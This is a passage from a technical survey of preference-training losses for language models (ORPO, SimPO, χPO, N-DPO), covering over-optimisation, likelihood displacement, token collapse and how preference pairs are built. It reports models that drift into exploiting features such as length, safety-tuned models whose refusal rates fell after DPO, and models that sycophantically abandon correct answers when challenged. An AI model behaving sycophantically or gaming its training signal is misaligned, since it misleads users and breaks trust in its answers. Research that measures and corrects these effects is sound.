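DPO normally follows a separate SFT stage, whereas odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) began with a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen responses alone, the rejected responses also became more likely. SFT teaches the general style that good and bad answers share, and it doesn't penalise the bad ones.

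ORPO adds a penalty:

L = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_c|x) / odds(y_r|x) ) ), where odds = P/(1 − P)

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or e raised to the average log-probability per token. It is not the probability of the whole response, which would be close to zero for any long text.

Suppose the chosen response in the worked example has 40 tokens and the rejected one 60. Their log-probabilities under the policy, −38 and −42, average −0.95 and −0.70 per token. Exponentiating these averages gives P = 0.39 and 0.50, so the odds are 0.63 and 0.99 and the odds-ratio loss is 0.94. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds about 0.09 to an SFT loss of 0.95, so the model is mainly trained to imitate the chosen response. Hong and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.25.

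The loss uses odds because the same two probabilities give a larger log-ratio as odds than as plain probabilities. It therefore becomes small before training has made the rejected response very unlikely, which matters when the model is still learning the basic task.

ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as standard DPO because it has no reference model to run. Only the SFT term restrains the policy, and it pulls the policy towards the chosen responses rather than the starting model. When Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to the same question, those from ORPO models were more alike than those from DPO models.

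"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" reported that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4's. Zephyr-β, built from the same base model with SFT and DPO, won 11.0%. Each figure had an uncertainty of about one point. In tests on smaller models with a reward model as the judge, ORPO lost to DPO at 125 million parameters and won at 1.3 billion. Some of the DPO baselines were weak. For instance, the paper's DPO run on Llama-2 produced outputs that could not be evaluated.

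### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

DPO trains a ratio between two models, but only the policy generates text. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) examined the training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the policy gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token. The worked example is such a pair, given the lengths above. DPO ranks it correctly, with a loss of 0.44, although the average is −0.70 for the rejected response and −0.95 for the chosen one.

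SimPO trains on the averages themselves:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss on this pair is 1.70.

Dividing by length is essential. Longer responses have lower total log-probabilities, so a loss that uses these totals has to inflate the probability of long text whenever the chosen response is the longer one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

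The target margin γ sets how far the chosen response should lead the rejected one. In this example, the averages have to differ by 0.5 to meet the target. Unlike IPO's target, γ does not cap the gap, because the logistic loss keeps widening it beyond the target. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%. As γ increased, the ranking of unseen pairs kept improving, but the quality of the answers rose and then fell. Meng and colleagues found that γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well, with β between 2 and 2.5. This β scales the per-token difference and does not penalize drift.

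Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a DPO implementation that keeps the reference model loaded. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a second copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory.

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence, which they credit to a low learning rate, varied data and language models' tendency to retain what they know. They also acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

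### The reported gains side by side

The KTO, ORPO and SimPO papers each reported that their own method matched or beat DPO. Meng and colleagues compared all of them on the same data, using two model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two starting points for each, and say they tuned every method thoroughly. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. IPO, SLiC-HF, KTO and ORPO all scored lower than DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups.

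The ranking was less stable on Arena-Hard, where SLiC-HF, KTO and ORPO all beat DPO with an instruction-tuned Mistral model. Meng and colleagues designed both the winning method and the comparison, used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in both benchmarks, and did not include PPO. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each new loss improved on the last.

The losses differ more clearly in what they require:

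| Loss | Labels | Reference model | What limits drift | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference pairs | yes | a push that weakens as the margin grows but never stops | β |
| IPO | preference pairs | yes | a target gap of 1/(2β), with a pull back beyond it | β |
| SLiC-HF | preference pairs and target texts | no | a hinge that stops at δ, and the SFT loss on the target texts | δ, λ |
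| KTO | single responses marked good or bad | yes | a push that fades away from the reference point, which rises with drift | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| ORPO | preference pairs | no | the SFT loss on chosen responses | λ |
| SimPO | preference pairs | no | no term in the loss; a low learning rate and varied data | β, γ |

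## Over-optimisation and falling probabilities in preference losses

Rafailov and colleagues showed in their 2024 scaling study that over-optimisation still occurs without a reward model. Preference losses can also make the chosen responses less likely. This is often harmless, but in one experiment, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them comply more often.

### Quality rises and then falls

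Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset of preference-labelled summaries. They trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC-HF, at seven values of β, for one pass through the data. They then used GPT-4 to compare summaries from the final models and four earlier checkpoints of each run with those in the dataset.

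A lower β lets the policy drift further from the reference model. For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from that model and then fell. With a low β, most runs peaked in the first quarter of the pass, before the model had seen most of the pairs, and then got worse. Repeating examples too often therefore cannot explain the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter models drifted much further than the larger ones at the same β and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other two losses did, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. Some of this advantage may come from using the same β for every loss, because a given β restrains IPO's squared loss more than DPO's logistic one. Tang and colleagues had found similar peak performance for all these losses once they tuned β for each.

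Gao's law also fitted the results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the data are better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows Gao's exact formula. Similar trends appeared with a Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's conversation data.

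The training loss, like the share of pairs ranked correctly, gave no warning of the decline.

### Longer answers

People often prefer longer answers, and DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a DPO model's answers kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving.

To measure how much the implicit reward depended on response length, they sampled responses to new prompts and fitted a linear regression of reward on length. Length explained much more of the variation in reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data.

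A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. It improved the 2.8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate, but quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. Training can therefore exploit other features besides length.

### Why the loss leaves room for drift

In RLHF, the reward model scores new text throughout training, and the policy can exploit scoring mistakes. Basic DPO never scores new text, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss constrains only the differences between responses in the dataset.

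They show this by rewriting DPO as a logistic regression. Each possible response has one unknown, its log-ratio, and each preference pair constrains the difference between two of these unknowns. A dataset might contain 100,000 pairs, but there are vastly more possible responses. Many different policies can therefore reach the same loss, including some that put most of their probability on responses nobody has compared, like the policy in the earlier example that gave 96% to response C.

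The algebra shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does happen in training, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree with three possible actions at each step. They trained a network on the preferred path and then on a single preference between two paths. Under all three losses, both paths became less likely, and some unseen paths gained a substantial share of the probability.

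A dataset can also be misleading about the responses it does contain. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two ways this happens. Through chance variation in the dataset, poor responses can look good and decent responses can look bad.

### How a chosen response becomes less likely

In the worked DPO example, log-probabilities of −44 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one would give the same margin and loss as −38 and −42, but the chosen response would be about 55 times less likely than under the reference model.

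*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss.

The gradients show when it happens. Each response has a direction in which a change to the model's weights raises its log-probability fastest. A DPO step moves along the chosen response's direction and away from the rejected one's, with equal weight on both. If the two directions are similar, moving away from the rejected response also lowers the chosen one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derived the exact condition. Under DPO, the chosen response becomes less likely when

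ρ × (length of the rejected gradient) > (length of the chosen gradient)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. With ρ = 0.8 and a rejected gradient 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the left side is 1.2 times the right, and both responses become less likely.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect in a very small setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of words. The chosen word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96.

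Sometimes the lost probability went to harmless variants. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely. Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. But these runs used one-word responses and a single training example, and the effect also appeared without SFT and with IPO.

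Razin and colleagues' explanation starts with the model's last layer, which represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Each word in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the word's score is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", so whatever the two words' vectors share cancels out.

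Here is an invented example with two numbers per word, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how plain it is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), and a small step in that direction changes the scores in these proportions:

| Word | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained much more than either.

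For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measured the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses by adding up the hidden vectors along each one. Their score is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The chosen responses' log-probability fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Every set was the same size, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

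### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and refusals were always preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

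After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain them.

The models refused so often at the start that more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In those pairs, DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, much as it had lowered the probability of "Never" to favour "No". Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

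As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on this small set raised the refusal rate. Keeping all the data and adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the rate less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept. A separate dataset, with human labels and responses from many models, caused no displacement.

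Filtering throws away most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use the similar pairs instead. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, without computing a gradient of a preference loss on those pairs. They report better length-adjusted win rates than existing preference losses.

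### When the fall is harmless

Some fall in the chosen responses' probability is expected, because developers often train the reference model on these responses first, which makes them resemble its samples. Averaged over samples from the reference model, log(π/π_ref) equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. Moving the policy's distribution away from the reference model's therefore lowers this average below zero.

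Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, with an average of −0.22, even though one response has become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate again rose and then declined as this average fall grew larger. A developer who prevented every fall might therefore also prevent some of the improvement.

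The fall in a response's probability may also come from just a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most log-probabilities rose or fell by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. A drop of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities barely change. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while its training responses become less likely.

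A long response has a tiny probability. If its log-probability is −40, its probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so reducing that to zero frees almost no probability for other text. The reduction does harm when the probabilities of similar responses also fall, as those of other refusals did in the safety experiment.

### χPO: a heavier penalty on drift

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation persists because the KL penalty is too weak. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives that response with a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is only 13.8. Yet it would take about a million samples from the reference model to see the response once, so a normal dataset would provide no information about its quality.

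The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows with the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. For the same policy, the average ratio is one million, which matches the amount of data needed to judge it. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty and then follows the DPO derivation. The result differs from DPO in one line:

L = −log σ( βφ(z_c) − βφ(z_r) ), where φ(z) = z + log z

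Here z is π/π_ref for each response, and DPO uses log z alone. At β = 0.1, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 from its starting value takes a 22,000-fold increase in probability under DPO but about a ninefold increase under χPO, so a mistaken reward moves the policy much less under χPO. The full method also limits the size of the difference inside σ.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples has four possible responses. The reference model usually writes A or D. It rarely writes B or C, and ten pairs sampled from it contain neither of them about 12% of the time. Suppose the model class allows only two possibilities: either B is excellent and C is worthless, or the reverse. The data cannot settle which. If B is the excellent one but the fit picks C, their formulas give these policies at β = 0.1:

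| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO has lowered the probability of both responses in the data and put almost all of the probability on one outside the data. If the fit had picked B instead, DPO's average reward would have been 0.97, against 0.62 for χPO. If B and C were equally likely to be picked, both methods would average about 0.5. In this example, then, χPO protects against the bad outcome but gains less when the fit happens to pick B.

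A larger β would also make DPO more cautious, but DPO would then learn less from the responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues constructed a harder case in which no value of β gives DPO a good balance between caution and learning. They also proved that adding an SFT term to DPO does not solve the problem in general.

Their guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs, χPO's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most roughly

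constant × √( C(π*) × log|Π| / n )

where C(π*) is the average of π*/π_ref over responses from π*, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. If the data cover a good policy well, C(π*) is small and χPO will do nearly as well as that policy. DPO's error depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, which may be extremely large.

The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference model, implicit rewards within a fixed range and a network that can represent the best policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards. The best β depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know, and a β chosen without it gives a weaker bound. The cap on the ratio also prevents χPO from making a rare but excellent response common. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with a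 squared one to extend the approach to corrupted or private labels.

### Holding the pair's probability steady

Other remedies act on displacement directly. Im and colleagues add a penalty when the total probability of the two responses changes:

λ × ( log[ (P_c + P_r) / (P_c,ref + P_r,ref) ] )²

Each P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO. The policy can still move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, but the penalty discourages it from lowering both. In the worked example, where the responses have 40 and 60 tokens, the penalty is about 65 times as large when their log-probabilities are −44 and −48 as when they are −38 and −42.

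Combined with a DPO loss that also averages over tokens, this gives N-DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Change on tests, DPO | Change on tests, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
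| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The same penalty helped SimPO less consistently. On OLMo it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but worsened the average change on the tests from −0.7 to −4.8. On Llama it slightly lowered the win rate but improved test scores. Simply raising the chosen response's probability can greatly reduce the win rate. DPO with an SFT term cut Llama's from 18.8% before preference training to 4.1%.

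Chen and colleagues instead propose reward calibration, which gives the chosen response's gradient more weight relative to the rejected one's when the rejected gradient is larger. The rejected response's probability is then more likely to fall while the chosen one's holds steady. Calibration raised a Mistral-7B DPO model's average on six tests from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the original run had failed badly, scoring close to chance on two multiple-choice tests. SimPO on the same model scored 36.4% with or without calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained half a point. Calibration therefore seems most useful when training is unstable.

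### Collapse onto a single token

In the most extreme failure, the model ranks responses very well but repeats one token endlessly when it writes. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of responses about driving. Their loss compared average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, but without a target margin. The model picked the best response in 99.5% of new lists, but when asked to write, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed in a similar way, though some did so only after longer training, up to six times the usual amount.

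They traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden vectors that was nearly the same at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. The loss depends only on this difference, so it did little to stop the shift from growing. Eventually the shift raised one token's score above those of all sensible alternatives.

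Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero. These interventions are strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse.

How far a loss drives the shift depends on when it stops pushing the two responses apart. Li and colleagues compared three losses on general chat data, starting from the Llama-2-7B base model. A reward model judged each trained model's answers against the base model's:

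| Loss | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate outputs, usual training | Degenerate outputs, three times as long | Win rate, usual training | Win rate, three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% | 26% | 17% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% | 7% | 6% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% | 68% | 66% |

DPO adds up log-ratios over the whole response, so a small gap per token is enough to make its loss low. The reference model does not explain why DPO avoids collapse, since training with the per-token loss collapsed even with a reference model. SimPO's low win rates are partly due to its starting point. Starting from a model that had already been through SFT, it won 63% of comparisons after the usual amount of training, but only 34% after three times as much.

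To prevent the collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the shared shift when computing the rejected responses' scores and add a penalty on the shift. On the driving data, this prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the usual training, and it reduced ranking accuracy only slightly. N-DPO's penalty did not prevent the build-up. With Llama-2, 78% of the probability that training had moved still went to a single token, and 18% of outputs were degenerate. On the chat data, the new method won 65% of comparisons, about the same as ordinary DPO, so it is most useful for losses that push much harder than DPO does.

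Across 17 Llama-2 runs on the chat data, models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate.

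## Where preference pairs come from and what they teach

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of loss. Razin and colleagues showed this by reversing the fall in refusals just by filtering the pairs. Developers get pairs from human annotators, from a model acting as judge, or from a rule that ranks answers by which model wrote them.

### Annotators, judges and rules

Human contractors made InstructGPT's comparisons, but developers have since largely moved to model judges, according to Song (2026) in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Model judges are cheaper and more consistent than people, who often disagree about complex reasoning and code.

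UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, set the pattern for judged pairs. Its makers collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored all 256,000 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the usual paired version, in which the response with the highest overall score is chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, is rejected. The labels match human judgement fairly well. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a reward model trained only on this data predicted people's choices in four human-labelled datasets about 6 points more accurately than earlier open reward models.

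According to Song, judges are also biased toward longer responses, whichever response comes first, and text from their own model family. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the order bias, and using a judge from another family reduces the bias toward its own family's text.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) estimate that GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or just under four cents each.

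A rule such as "the larger model's answer is chosen" can label pairs without a human or model judge. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it agreed with the rule 80.5% of the time. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that the rule picked the correct answer 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Those figures cover only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, which were less than a quarter of the total. In most of the others, both answers were wrong.

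### The effect of wrong labels

DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, so if a random share ε of the labels are wrong, each wrong label cancels a right one. The average gradient is then 1 − 2ε times what it would be with correct labels, which is 60% at ε = 0.2, 10% at 0.45 and zero at 0.5.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that noise in preference labels lowers win rates more steeply as it increases. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels are random.

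Several variants of DPO try to limit the damage from wrong labels. cDPO replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability based on an assumed error rate (*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, 2026). At an assumed rate of 20%, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so widening the margin further raises the loss. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) instead restricts the penalty on rejected responses to the tokens it scores as risky. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered TLRS-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 result by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for ordinary DPO.

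### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference (the "delta") between two answers that are no better than its own, even when SFT on the better of the two would make the model worse.

Their clearest demonstration uses a quality that anyone can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with only two or three:

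| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO kept increasing the number, far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. This kind of extrapolation lets a model improve on its examples, but it can also ruin the model's answers.

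The next test looked at general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen answer could be better than what it already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7, and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

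At full scale, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's SFT model and its original prompts, taking every chosen response from Qwen-2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from Tülu 3's own judged pairs, which relied on much stronger models. Qwen-2.5-3B itself averages only 57.5, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the Tülu model started at 31.2, so some of the gain could come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. GSM8K, a school mathematics test, gives clearer evidence that a model can improve by learning from weaker ones. Pairs from two small Llama models raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better Llama scored only 75.7.

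Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets did harm, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

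### Why a gap can teach

The theory treats a model as a direction in a space with many dimensions and the truth as another direction. The smaller the angle between them, the more accurate the model. Let α be the cosine of that angle, with α₀ for the student, α_c for the model whose labels are chosen and α_r for the one whose labels are rejected. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. A small step helps if

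(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are.

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. The right side is usually smaller, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student if training stops before the teachers' errors build up. The proof covers a simple linear classifier and assumes the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors.

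*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) disputes how much the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. It argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that a large gap helps mainly because the chosen responses tend to be better. Geng and colleagues' results partly support this, since chosen responses from a much weaker model gave smaller gains. But once the chosen responses matched the student model's level, improving them further added little.

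The preferred response also doesn't have to be correct, or the rejected one wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.0% when it was trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and it also rose when the preference was reversed. All four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions ended within 1.1 points of each other, so most of the gain did not come from the correctness labels. Training on 5,000 pairs selected by how much better the steps of one solution followed from each other worked at least as well as training on the full 16,500.

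### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute used delta learning in a full training pipeline for Olmo 3, its later family of open models, with DPO between SFT and RLVR. The preference data for the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, contain about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Another 125,000 are judged pairs, for which GPT-4.1 compared responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations.

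The judged pairs disappointed at first. A newer judge and newer models gave no improvement over the data for the previous Olmo, probably because most of the responses were now good and the pairs had little contrast. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes the fix: put weak models in every comparison and take the worst response as the rejected one. These are averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

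| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs, first attempt | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the Olmo team tuned the dataset size. They also limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens, because both the judge and the size rule favoured long answers.

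For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, the team used the same Qwen3-32B responses in two ways. Further SFT on them lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, with them as the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. This is strong evidence that training on the contrast between responses can improve a model when imitating the preferred ones does not, but weaker evidence about learning from weak answers, because Qwen3-32B scored 83.2 on the same tests, well above the model being trained.

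Reusing the pairs to train another model can require changes to the training setup. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on Olmo 3's Think pairs at first made a model less accurate than it was after SFT. This model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. DPO helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts.

### What else separates the two models

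Two models differ in style as well as quality, and a fixed pairing turns every such difference into a clue about the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong the clue is. If a feature appears in a share p_c of one model's responses and p_r of the other's, a guess based on that feature alone finds the chosen response with accuracy

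1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

Suppose the chosen response always comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, then picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither has them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs averages out random errors but doesn't weaken this pattern. Drawing responses from many models does weaken it, because the response from the model that uses more bullet points is then sometimes the rejected one.

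Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on both kinds of data. Judged pairs from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from a single pairing lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points across the several pairings tested. Geng and colleagues had found the two kinds about equal on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so the benefit of delta learning seems to vary with the model being trained and the pairing.

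### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A fixed pairing can also pass on behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues traced one such case in Olmo 3. They asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model abandoned its correct answer.

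| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% |
| After RLVR (final model) | 33.0% |
| SFT model + DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT model + DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT model + DPO on delta-learning pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |

Tülu 3 is a useful check because its official preference data are all judged. Its rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

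The increase depends on how the user words the challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO made almost no difference.

Blank and colleagues' explanation follows from what DPO fits. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses in unknown order, the probability that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂ is

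σ( log(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − log(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)) )

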